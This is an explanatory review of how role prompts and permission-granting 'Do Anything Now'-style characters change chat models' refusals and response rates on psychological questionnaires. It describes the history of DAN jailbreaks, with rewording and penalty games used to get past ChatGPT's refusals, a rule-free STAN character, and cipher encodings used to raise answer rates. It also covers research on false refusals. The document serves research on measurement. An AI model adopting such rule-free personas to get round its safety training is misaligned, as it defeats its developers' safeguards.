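# Telling language models to pretend they can do anything: effects on response rates and refusals

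## What refusals, non-responses and permission-granting prompts are

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to hold a conversation. Chat models decline requests that their developers regard as dangerous, and they sometimes decline harmless ones too. For example, a model given a personality questionnaire may reply that an AI has no personality to report. People who want an answer anyway often put text before the question, such as an instruction to answer as a person taking the test or to pretend to be an agent who can do anything.

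A preamble is text that sets how the model should answer what follows. Many preambles supply a persona, which is an identity or character for the model to adopt or speak for. A permission-granting preamble describes the model, or the character it plays, as free of its usual limits. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked, and it is a false refusal if the request was safe to answer. Survey researchers are concerned with a broader category, non-response, which covers every reply that yields no usable answer.

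### Why a chat model declines

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents such as news articles, code and forum conversations continue. To predict dialogue and fiction well, it must imitate many sorts of speaker. A developer can then get a rudimentary assistant by formatting a document as an exchange between a "User" and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's lines. In post-training, the developer reinforces helpful lines and suppresses harmful or ineffective ones. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training refines one character of the many learned in pretraining. In a shorter account, also called *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that the theory is complete.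 If the theory is roughly right, a prompt that assigns a role asks the model for a different character from the one post-training shaped, and that character may or may not share the Assistant's habit of declining requests.

Company policy also shapes what the Assistant may say. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a *Model Spec* (2025) that sets out how its models should behave. In one sample exchange, a user asks whether the model prefers the current or the former president, and the approved reply begins by disclaiming any personal political beliefs. Such disclaimers are therefore often intended. Personality tests probably draw them for a similar reason. An item about feeling lonely at parties assumes a life that the Assistant character does not have, and a model trained to be honest has reason to say so.

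A simple request can change some of these habits. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. Objectivity is a default, but only an explicit instruction changes it. In another sample exchange in the *Model Spec*, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI approves a flat "No" with reasons and marks disclaiming any opinion as a violation. So an assigned viewpoint changes what the rules call for. Telling the model that it has no rules is weaker than it looks, because on paper users have no authority to lift a hard rule.

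The same document also permits answers that don't reflect any view. When a user insists that the model pick a side in an unspecified debate, the approved reply has the model say it is flipping an imaginary coin and then answer "yes". Researchers running a questionnaire study could easily score that "yes" as a valid answer.

OpenAI has revised the document since then, and the current text dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced a reorganisation around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new text calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the order of authority is fundamentally the same and that users can still explicitly override user-level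 principles. Each version describes an aim, and OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its deployed models did not yet fully follow the document.

### Four kinds of preamble

A light role, such as "a person taking this test", has almost no character detail. It removes the objection that an AI cannot take the test and leaves everything else about the respondent unspecified.

An expert role tells the model that it is competent in some field. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, told each model that it was a medical GPT model with clinical decisions to make, then asked it 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They also told it to respond with a single letter. This is a forced choice, an instruction to pick one of the listed options and say nothing else. Roles and forced choices often appear together, and a study that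 adds both at once cannot show which of them produced the answers. The prompt in the appendix also describes the decisions as for research purposes only, which comes close to granting permission.

A social identity makes the model speak for a kind of person, described by traits such as age, party or religion. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 14B and Mistral 7B, two small and now dated open models, profiles of respondents in an affordable-housing experiment. It removed the cues about party and housing tenure, separately and together. In another test, it kept the profiles fixed and changed only the task, asking the model to continue as the respondent, predict one plausible response, or complete a survey record. The identity and the instruction for using it are therefore separate parts of a prompt, even though many prompts combine them.

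The last kind is a character whom the prompt describes as free of rules. This is the purest form of permission-granting preamble, and it often includes no profession or demographic details. Whether it is a jailbreak, a prompt that aims to get output that safety training should prevent, depends on the request that follows. It is one if the request is for weapon-making instructions, but if the request is a questionnaire item about enjoying parties, it is a roundabout way of asking for an answer. The phrase about an agent who can do anything refers to this whole family of prompts, not to one standard wording.

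### "Do Anything Now"

The most famous prompts of this kind are called "Do Anything Now", or DAN. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced them to a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker. He posted the first version on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in December 2022, soon after the chatbot's release, and the post rose to the top of the forum. Playing the character, ChatGPT offered views on Hitler, said the CIA had killed President Kennedy, and predicted to the minute when uncontrollable machine intelligence would arrive in 2045. ChatGPT made up that prediction, since nobody could know the exact time.

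Within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked. ChatGPT would refuse certain questions, including some about covid-19, even while it played the character. Users reworded the prompt and posted numbered new versions. By February 2023 a plain request to pretend was not enough, and another Reddit user wrote a fifth version, which went viral. It added a game that threatened ChatGPT with a penalty for dropping the role. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing loopholes as they appeared. The company declined to comment on DAN, although its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told The Washington Post in December that it was updating the model weekly.

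OpenAI gave a fuller response that April in Metz (2023), *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. A spokesperson said that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from the results, but that it warns or suspends users who continually break its policies and may ban them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that it was considering a bounty programme or a network of outside testers. By then another student, Alex Albert, was running a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. One prompt from the site, which cast ChatGPT as an evil confidant, appeared to work only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4, which had stronger restrictions.

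Some people used these prompts for harmless requests. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Metz that he had used one to get a forecast of the college basketball champion, which ChatGPT had resisted giving. It named Gonzaga, which did not win. These models are long obsolete, and the wordings stopped working quickly, which is a reason to report the model and date with any measured effect of a preamble.

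### Kinds of non-response

In a plain refusal, the model declines to answer and stops. A disclaimer opens with words such as "As an AI language model" and may be followed by an answer. A two-sided answer lays out the arguments without picking an option. OpenAI's early guidelines encouraged two-sided answers. Kopytoff (2023) reported that ChatGPT was supposed to offer the viewpoints of others on touchy subjects.

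Other non-responses have mechanical causes. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) excluded two of GPT-4o mini's replies because they were still empty lists after three attempts. For another model, the researchers had to raise the limit on reply length from 400 tokens (word fragments) to 2,000 because its output was cut off, a problem that giving the model a role would not have fixed. A filter outside the model may also block the output, possibly in response to the wording of the prompt.

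The appendix to the medical study by Schmidgall and colleagues shows how much these causes can differ under the same preamble. All six models, now superseded, received the same expert role and forced choice. In some tests, the researchers also added one or two worked examples to teach the models to resist misleading hints. The table gives the percentage of questions without a usable answer.

| Model | No example | One example | Two examples |
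|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5.9 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 18.7 | 21.9 | 30.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 26.6 | 94.4 | 99.5 |

PaLM 2's blank responses came from Google's safety filter, which classified one blocked prompt as medical content with a high probability of harm. Llama 2 and PMC-Llama, a model with extra medical training, gave nonsensical answers, gave several answers at once, or refused to answer.

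Whether unanswered questions count as wrong affects how the models rank. Schmidgall and colleagues mostly excluded unanswered questions from their accuracy figures, which put PaLM 2 (42.9%) ahead of Llama 2 (35.7%). Counting them as wrong puts Llama 2 (about 34%) ahead of PaLM 2 (about 31%).

Not every non-response is a fault. About 5% of the exam questions refer to a photograph that is missing from the dataset. The researchers quote a reply in which GPT-4 declined to diagnose such a case and asked for more information, which they call reasonable, whereas GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral guessed every time. The table nevertheless lists no non-responses for GPT-4, so it either omits such replies or counts them differently.

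### How researchers count refusals

Studies in this literature often report two rates. The valid response rate is the share of questions that receive an answer the study's scoring rule accepts. The compliance rate is the share of requests that the model carries out, counting only requests it should or might decline. A researcher with a questionnaire usually wants a high valid response rate, while a high compliance rate can be a safety failure. Both rates depend on how the replies are classified.

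In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) sent offensive and harmless prompts to the ChatGPT of the time and tried to label each reply as compliance or refusal. They found a continuum and ended up with eight labels. Of the 1,706 replies they kept, 1,060 complied and 346 rejected the request. Another 215 answered a related but more acceptable question, 61 contradicted an assumption in the prompt, 21 disavowed an answer and then gave it, and three urged the user to consider ethics or safety. The researchers then merged everything except compliance into refusal, which gives a refusal rate of 38%, compared with 20% if only outright rejections are counted.

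The easiest way to detect refusals is to search replies, often only their opening words, for stock phrases. "Cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model" were strong signs of refusal in the same data. This search misses replies that politely answer a different question, and it wrongly counts replies that apologise and then answer. A model told to play a pirate may also refuse without saying that it is an AI language model, so a word search may make it look as if a preamble removed refusals when it only changed their wording.

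A second model can classify the replies instead. The best of the three classifiers that Reuter and Schulze trained agreed with their own labels 96.5% of the time, and the worst 86.7%. Even the best classifier's 3.5% error rate is as large as some differences between preambles that a researcher might want to detect. A model can, however, recover answers that rigid matching would miss. Llama 2 often named the right option inside a sentence when told to give a single letter, and Schmidgall and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to extract those answers. When a model judges whether replies follow a set of rules, the results also depend on how it interprets them. The main analysis in *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules, used the same model as both candidate and judge, and a model may well miss the same problems when judging as it did when answering.

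Human coders are best at classifying partial answers and irony, but they are slow and their opinions can bias their labels. Reuter and Schulze suggested using several coders to reduce this bias. They also suggested giving the model each prompt several times, because its replies vary between runs and a single label doesn't show how likely the model is to refuse.

### What missing answers do to a result

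Suppose that a model receives 100 agree-or-disagree items, answers 70 of them and agrees with 60% of those, which makes 42 agreements. The other 30 items might all have been agreements, or none of them. Over the whole questionnaire the share of agreement therefore lies somewhere between 42% and 72%. More generally, if the model answers a share *r* of the items and a share *p* of those answers is "agree", then

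*rp* ≤ share agreeing over all items ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*).

The width of the range is 1 − *r*, regardless of *p*. If a preamble raises *r* to 0.9 and *p* stays at 0.6, the range narrows to 54–64%.

The range is useful because the missing answers might not have looked like the others. In one replication in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and four other models, all since overtaken by newer ones, left many questions unanswered in the control conditions. In another replication, the non-response rate varied with the instructions about motivation, and the pattern depended more on the study than on the model family. When one experimental group loses more answers than another, that alone can change the measured difference between them.

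The narrower range is an improvement only if the preamble hasn't changed the answers themselves. Arithmetic alone can sometimes reveal a change. If the preamble raises both *r* and *p* to 0.9, the new range runs from 81% to 91%. Even if the model had agreed with all 30 items it originally left blank, the total would have fallen short of 81%, so at least nine disagreements must have become agreements. Overlapping ranges are much weaker evidence that the answers stayed the same, because a preamble could reverse many answers in both directions and leave the total unchanged. Comparing the two sets item by item is a better test, but it can't check the answers that the preamble added, because there are no earlier answers to compare them with.

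## Response rates on questionnaires with and without a role

*AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested what a role adds by asking six chat models the same questions with and without one. The 777 questions came from 21 psychological scales written for humans and covered 112 subcategories, such as extraversion and fear of failure. All of the scales are Likert scales, on which the respondent picks a number to show agreement with a statement, for example from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

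In the baseline condition, the prompt contained only the scale. In a second condition, the scale followed a light role, which told the models to answer as someone taking a psychological assessment and to draw on their authentic emotions and thoughts. Xie and colleagues wanted a role with as little content as possible because that content can affect the answers. In their example, a model playing a bomb disposal expert will probably report that it decides by rational analysis rather than by feeling.

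A third condition used a permission-granting preamble. The researchers looked through a public collection of "Do Anything Now" prompts on GitHub and found that the mainstream models already blocked most of them. One character, STAN ("Strive To Avoid Norms"), still worked, and it is the study's only example of a rule-breaking character. Its results probably overstate how well such characters work in general, since the blocked prompts would presumably have done worse.

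The six models, all since superseded, were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero and averaged five runs. GPT-4o then audited all the replies, including its own. It checked whether the number in each reply matched the explanation beside it, discarded clearly invalid replies and extracted the numbers from the rest. The table gives the valid response rates in per cent.

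| Model | No preamble | Rule-breaking character | Light role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.71 | 85.38 | 92.22 |
| GPT-4 | 56.52 | 79.79 | 97.70 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 78.71 | 49.65 | 86.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.26 | 98.66 | 96.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.94 | 81.39 | 77.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.59 | 94.07 | 92.09 |
| Average | 70.12 | 81.49 | 90.40 |

The light role raised every model's response rate. On average, models gave usable answers to about 158 more questions with it than with the bare scales, which removed about two thirds of the missing answers. GPT-4 gained the most, 41 percentage points, and went from the second-lowest rate to the highest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 28 points each, although Claude still gave no valid answer to more than a fifth of the questions. The other three models had answered most questions with the bare scales and gained between 7 and 9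 points.

The character also raised response rates on five of the six models, and it beat the light role on three of them, by 2.3 points on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3.5 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.0 on DeepSeek-R1. Its average is lower mainly because it cut GLM-4-Plus's rate from 78.71% to 49.65%. Without that model, the light role's lead shrinks from 8.9 points to about 3.4. Excluding GPT-4 as well removes most of the remaining lead, and both preambles then average just under 90%.

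Xie and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak character is not the best way to raise response rates. They suggest that the light role does better because it is less likely to trigger the models' defences. The GLM-4-Plus result fits that explanation, but a single rate per model can't confirm it. GLM-4-Plus could have scored 49.65% because it recognised the prompt and refused, or because it stayed in character and rambled without giving a number. The table supports only the narrower claim that the light role never lowered a model's response rate, while the jailbreak character lowered one model's rate a great deal.

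The researchers also tried encoding the questions in either Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. The average response rate fell to 67.47% with Base64 and 44.54% with the cipher, and they concluded that such encodings cannot raise response rates. But Base64 without any role raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 49.94% to 75.92%, almost as far as the light role did, and GPT-4o's from 63.71% to 81.57%. Many of these two models' non-responses seem to have depended on the question being in plain text. This interpretation calls for some caution, because a model can misread an encoded question and still return a number with a fitting explanation.

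### What the gain consists of

Xie and colleagues describe the missing answers as refusals, but their scoring rule also excludes other kinds of reply. One of their examples asks whether the respondent prefers to meet new people at a party or to talk with a few old friends. They count a reply as invalid if it says that an AI cannot attend parties, but also if it says that both options are equally important, which a human interviewer might well record as "no preference". The baseline's 30% of missing answers is therefore an upper limit on its refusal rate, which could be much lower.

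The rule also treats similar replies differently. Many Likert scales have a midpoint, such as 3 for "neither agree nor disagree". An even-handed paragraph could pass the audit if the model adds a 3, since the number matches the explanation, but not without a number. Some of the gain may come from models that still took neither side but now gave the midpoint. A count of midpoint answers in each condition would show whether this happened.

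The light role also combines two changes. It specifies who is answering, and it includes a request for authentic emotions and thoughts, which Xie and colleagues added to discourage answers that please both sides. They did not test either change alone, so the 20-point gain can only be attributed to the combination.

### How far the preambles moved the scores

A preamble that fills gaps may also change answers that the model would have given anyway. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the field in *Large language model psychometrics*, note that instructions to role-play may alter the personality and values that a model displays. Xie and colleagues measured the change in each subcategory with this formula:

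*bias* = 100% × sum of (score with preamble − score without) ÷ (*N* × highest possible score)

Here *N* is the number of items in the subcategory that received a valid answer in both conditions. Suppose a subcategory has ten items on a five-point scale, and a model gives valid answers to eight of them in both conditions. If the preamble raises two of those answers by one point each and doesn't change the other six, the bias is 2 ÷ (8 × 5), or 5%.

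The average bias was 3.3% in the positive direction and 2.1% in the negative direction under the light role, compared with 9.8% and 6.9% under the rule-breaking character. On a five-point scale, 3.3% is about a sixth of a point per item and 9.8% is about half a point. Under the light role, 86 of the 112 subcategories moved by less than 4%. Xie and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people's scores also fluctuate between sittings and a model's answers can vary slightly even at temperature zero. Comparing their five baseline runs with one another would have shown how much of the 3.3% is ordinary variation. They attribute the larger shift under the rule-breaking character to the stronger personality that the prompt creates.

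Opposite changes within a subcategory cancel out in this formula, even though the positive and negative subcategories are averaged separately. The formula also divides by the highest score instead of the range, which makes the percentages smaller. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible shift is four points, which counts as 80%.

A bigger weakness is that the formula drops every item without a valid baseline answer, and those are the items the role was meant to get answered. GPT-4 gave valid answers to 56.52% of the questions without the role and 97.70% with it, so at least 42% of its answers under the role have no baseline answer to compare with. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the minimum is about 36%, and over all six models it is 22%. The role also has the most to supply on these questions, because the model would not answer them as itself. The low bias shows that the light role changed average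 scores little on questions the models already answered without it. The bias figures don't measure whether the extra answers are stable.

In the same study, Xie and colleagues also translated the scales and the light role into seven other languages and used the same formula to compare the scores with the English ones. In 43 subcategories, the scores in at least one language differed from the English scores by between 5% and 20.2%. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love. Extraversion scores were 8.2% higher in Russian. By this measure, translating a questionnaire can change the results several times as much as adding a light role.

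### Rewording the question instead

A role gives the model a life to report on, but researchers can instead ask questions that don't presuppose one. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* with a test called TRAIT. They used GPT-4 and a large database of everyday situations to expand 71 statements from two human questionnaires into 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory, which covers five broad personality traits, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. For instance, "I'm outgoing and sociable" became a question from someone who takes walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends spoils the peace, and wants advice. Two of the four options fit a sociable adviser and two fit a less sociable one.

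Lee and colleagues compared refusal rates on TRAIT and on tests that ask for self-description. They used eight now-outdated models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2B, OLMo 7B, two versions of Mistral 7B and two of Tulu 2 7B. The table shows the average percentage of questions the models refused, both when writing freely and when choosing from listed options.

| Test | Free answer | Multiple choice |
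|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory (44 items) | 53.9 | 30.8 |
| IPIP-NEO (300 items on the same five traits) | 49.5 | 28.1 |
| Short Dark Triad (27 items) | 45.7 | 27.7 |
| Model-written self-descriptions, Big Five | 41.7 | 17.4 |
| Model-written self-descriptions, Dark Triad | 40.6 | 14.8 |
| TRAIT, Big Five | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| TRAIT, Dark Triad | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The models refused about half of the human self-assessment items when they could write freely. Listing the options lowered refusals by more than a third on each of those tests, although Lee and colleagues saw no significant improvement. The eight models still refused about 40% of the model-written items, which are yes-or-no statements that Anthropic generated specifically for evaluating language models, so writing the questions for machines made only a modest difference. Refusals fell much more when the models no longer had to describe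 themselves, which fits the researchers' suspicion that introspection triggers the refusals.

These figures are not directly comparable with AIPsychoBench's baseline, because TRAIT counted refusals, AIPsychoBench counted every reply without a valid score, and the two tested different models. Within its own comparison, though, TRAIT removed almost all refusals without assigning any role.

Advice to someone else may not measure the same thing as a self-description. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 240 direct statements and 60 scenario questions about the same habits of chat models, such as refusing too readily. The 25 models' rankings on the statements were unrelated to their rankings on the scenarios (average correlation −0.07). This result may not apply to TRAIT, which uses different scenarios, but it makes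 it risky to treat a scenario as a rewording of a statement that the model declined to answer.

### Do newer models still need a role?

The same study by Contreras suggests that the old problem of models not answering has nearly vanished on ordinary questionnaires. It tested 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model received each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation, preceded only by a short instruction to reply in JSON, a structured format that a program can read. Contreras obtained 258,097 replies and extracted an answer from 99.96% of them. Every model refused fewer than 0.1% of the items.

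Contreras worded the new items to ask what the model tends to do and avoided asking what it feels. That wording alone doesn't explain the low refusal rate, because the models also answered the Big Five Inventory, the human questionnaire on which Lee and colleagues had recorded 53.9% refusals. About 33,000 of the replies must have been to that inventory. Even if these included every unreadable reply, more than 99% of them would be usable. The JSON instruction probably helped, because it leaves little room for a disclaimer. But the older models refused almost a third of the same inventory even when they only had to choose an option, so format is unlikely to explain the whole change.

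Questions about a model's own fate are harder. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, deletion of their weights and loss of memory between conversations. Hung used five question formats for each outcome. Some asked for a choice between two outcomes, some tested for the point at which a model would give up a reward to avoid a cost, and one asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. The table shows the percentage of each type of reply. The small remainders were hedges, evasions and technical errors.

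| Model | Valid | Refused | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 0.3 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 | 18.4 | 14.7 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 37.1 | 1.3 | 54.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the only one of the eight models that refused often, and refusals made up only half of its missing answers. Hermes 3, an older open model, failed mostly for mechanical reasons, with nearly a third of its replies hitting the length limit. All eight models had passed a 50-question screen for refusals before the study, so the short pilot did little to predict the missing answers in the study.

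The rate of valid answers also depended on the format. Across all the models, it was 92.3% for a format that described rising costs in words and 71.9% for the exchange-rate format. Every scorable exchange rate from Claude Opus 4.8 was exactly zero, as were 96% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A program accepts a zero as valid, but outcomes that all score zero can't be ranked, so a high response rate can include answers that aren't useful. Claude, Hermes and Llama were missing so many scores that Hung had to leave all three out of the main analysis.

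A light role might well have filled some of these gaps, but the answers would have been useless to a researcher who wants to know what Claude prefers, because they would have described the preferences of an imaginary person taking a test. This objection is weaker for personality scales, where many researchers are content to measure a pattern in the output without deciding whose personality it is.

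Researchers still often give models a role. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 psychological inventories, in Russian, to 22 models. They tried several prompts in advance and kept the one that drew the fewest refusals and the most valid answers, without looking at the psychological scores. That prompt gave the model a light role, a human taking a psychological questionnaire, and told it to give the first answer that came to mind, answer according to its own views, skip nothing and reply in JSON. Ignoring the scores prevented the researchers from choosing a prompt for the personality it produced. The prompt could still have affected the personality, though, and the study has no condition without a role to check this.

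With that prompt, 11 of the 22 models had no missing responses, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4. The other 11 had 105 missing responses in total, compared with 9,642 collected entries. If the researchers counted both in the same units, about 1% of responses were missing. DeepSeek-R1, the oldest DeepSeek model in the group, had 53 of the 105, followed by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with 17. GPT-6 Luna, among the newest models in the study, had seven.

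Fedorinina and colleagues looked at why the two worst models failed. The small OpenAI model explicitly refused on safety grounds or asked for more information about the user. DeepSeek-R1 usually attempted the task, and they attributed its missing answers to formatting. Elsewhere they write that it refused to answer the attachment questionnaire, so they evidently did not distinguish clearly between refusals and formatting failures. Either way, an average of 1% is weak evidence about the effect of the role, because Contreras got an even lower rate without one.

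Very recent models can still fail to give direct answers on individual tasks. *Just Be Human* (2026), a study of ways to detect language models posing as people, collected answers from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to tasks that reveal cognitive biases. On a task about egocentric bias, Gemini 3.6 Flash discussed the dilemma without answering directly in 90% of its first attempts. The researchers repeated the question until they had 200 direct answers, which suited their purpose because a rambling reply would have made the model too easy to detect. In a study of response rates, the same procedure would turn a rate of about 10% into 100%, and the answers would come only from the minority of attempts in which the model took a side.

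A role doesn't guarantee answers on a sensitive topic. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), researchers told models to simulate a thoughtful, emotionally aware woman answering a survey about abortion, and to pick one listed option for each item. Only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, refused outright. It objected in some cases to promoting abortion, in others to stigmatising answer options, and in others to the involvement of a minor. The researchers counted a persona as refused if it failed to complete the survey in any one of three runs, which gives a higher refusal rate than counting each run separately. These refusals concerned the survey's subject, which stayed the same when the model was given a human role.

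None of these 2025 and 2026 studies tested current models on the same scale under all three conditions: no preamble, a light role and a rule-breaking character. AIPsychoBench's 20-point gain has therefore been shown only for models from 2023 to early 2025. Contreras's evidence suggests that response rates on a standard personality inventory can no longer rise that much for most models, because fewer than 1% of the answers are missing to begin with.

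### When the session causes the refusal

A role that works on the first item of a long questionnaire may not last to the final one. Speed (2023) describes such a failure in detail in *Assessing the nature of large language models*. Speed wanted to give personality tests to GPT-3.5, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The model kept pointing out that it was an AI without feelings, so Speed began each session by asking it to pretend that it was not an AI. GPT-3.5 always agreed, sometimes explaining that it had made up a persona with positive human traits and sometimes that it was answering as it thought a human would.

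Other models stayed in the role less reliably. GPT-3 did so for only two or three items before its disclaimers returned. GPT-4 presented its answers as coming from a simulated human perspective and still sometimes added that it was an AI language model. GPT-3.5 needed only an occasional reminder. On 12 June 2023, Speed gave it the MMPI-2, a clinical inventory of 567 true-or-false statements, which took more than three and a half hours to type in.

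At item 489, which concerned drugs and alcohol, GPT-3.5 refused to keep pretending and said it was unable to. It still refused after Speed pointed out that it had been pretending for hours. Speed then opened a new chat, repeated the request to pretend and the instructions, skipped item 489 and finished the inventory without trouble. GPT-3.5 answered 566 of the 567 items, a valid response rate of 99.8%, but this figure doesn't reflect the refusal to continue or the use of two separate conversations. Speed acknowledges that the new start might have invalidated the test. A built-in check also found that GPT-3.5 had answered "true" far too often.

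Speed argues that the content of item 489 cannot have caused the refusal, because earlier items on the same topic had not led to one. This is some evidence, but a slightly different wording can be enough to trigger a refusal. Skipping the item in the new chat removed the best chance to test the explanation. If GPT-3.5 had answered item 489 at the start of a fresh conversation, the length of the old one would have been the likely cause, whereas a second refusal would have made the item itself more likely.

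Within weeks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 went from accepting the preamble to rejecting it, though their names had not changed. When Speed repeated the inventory on 28 July, GPT-3.5 could no longer keep up the pretence reliably and began to refuse on ethical grounds. Speed stopped at item 190. On 4 August both models refused the opening request. GPT-4 replied that it should not pretend to be human, and gave a similar reply when asked to try again. Less than a month earlier, it had completed most of the other tests. Speed suspected that OpenAI had tightened the models' restrictions.

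A later study, Gupta's *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026), shows more clearly how a session can produce refusals by itself. It tested for the opposite fault, in which a model gives a substantive answer when it should ask for clarification, defer or decline. Gupta gave 400 vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts to four models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic under two system prompts, and collected 3,200 replies. The models answered anyway in 58.0% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a run of refusals on the ambiguous prompts.

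The run of refusals turned out to be an artefact of the first analysis, which gave the prompts one after another in a continuous session. Gupta repeated the work with a separate session for every prompt and three repetitions, and concluded that the refusals came from the shared session rather than from a stable property of the model. The models were still generally ready to answer bad questions. In the continuous session, each refusal probably made the next more likely because it stayed in the text the model was continuing. This would also explain why arguing with GPT-3.5 failed at item 489 and a new chat succeeded, though Speed's single case can't establish it.

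Others have proposed that pressure to refuse builds up over a conversation. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) looks for patterns of refusal that emerge over long sessions with one commercial model. Because it is a qualitative study of naturally occurring conversations, it cannot separate the effect of length from that of topic. Gupta's rerun is better evidence because it changed how the researcher delivered the prompts, and the refusals went away.

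The practical remedy is to start a new conversation for every item, as Contreras did. However, a person filling in a questionnaire remembers earlier answers and may try to be consistent, and separate conversations remove that influence. Fedorinina and colleagues instead put the whole questionnaire into one prompt, which shows the model all the items at once and gives it the context to identify the kind of test.

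How the questions are presented can change the answers drastically, even when the model answers all of them. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, cast chatbots as psychotherapy clients, a much more elaborate role than a person taking a test. ChatGPT (in GPT-5 versions), Grok 4 and Gemini 3 accepted the role. The researchers then gave them clinical questionnaires, either one item per turn or all at once. On a worry questionnaire with a maximum score of 80, ChatGPT's extended-thinking mode scored 80 when given one item at a time and 16 when given all the items together. ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the complete questionnaires and gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. Gemini often recognised them too, but still reported severe symptoms.

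The manner of the imaginary therapist had a similarly large effect. On a seven-item anxiety scale given one item at a time, 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% of those with a cognitive therapist produced scores that would indicate moderate or severe anxiety in a human. No sessions with a neutral therapist, or one who kept firm boundaries, did. Khadangi and colleagues report that Claude repeatedly declined to treat the questionnaires as measures of its own inner experience, said that it had no feelings and redirected the concern to the user.

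## Refusals caused by assigned identities

A light role usually raises the share of questions that a model answers, but a role with a social identity can lower it. In studies from 2023 and 2024, some models attempted a problem when asked directly but declined it when playing a disabled, religious or Black person. A larger experiment in 2025 confirmed that identities can cause refusals but found that the choice of model and task matters more.

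### Abstaining in character

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave four models 19 personas and tested them on 24 sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The models, all long superseded, were GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and two versions of GPT-3.5. Most of the detailed results are for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When it played a physically disabled person, it often replied that its disability prevented it from doing calculations. As a religious person it replied that it had no expertise in physics, and as a Trump supporter it replied that it cared about the president's policies and knew little chemistry. When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

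These replies differ from refusals on safety grounds because GPT-3.5 was playing a character and gave that character a stereotyped limitation. This was partly due to the instructions, one of which was to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. The loss of accuracy also depended on which instruction was used. For the physically disabled persona, it averaged 40% over all three instructions and was 53% with the worst one.

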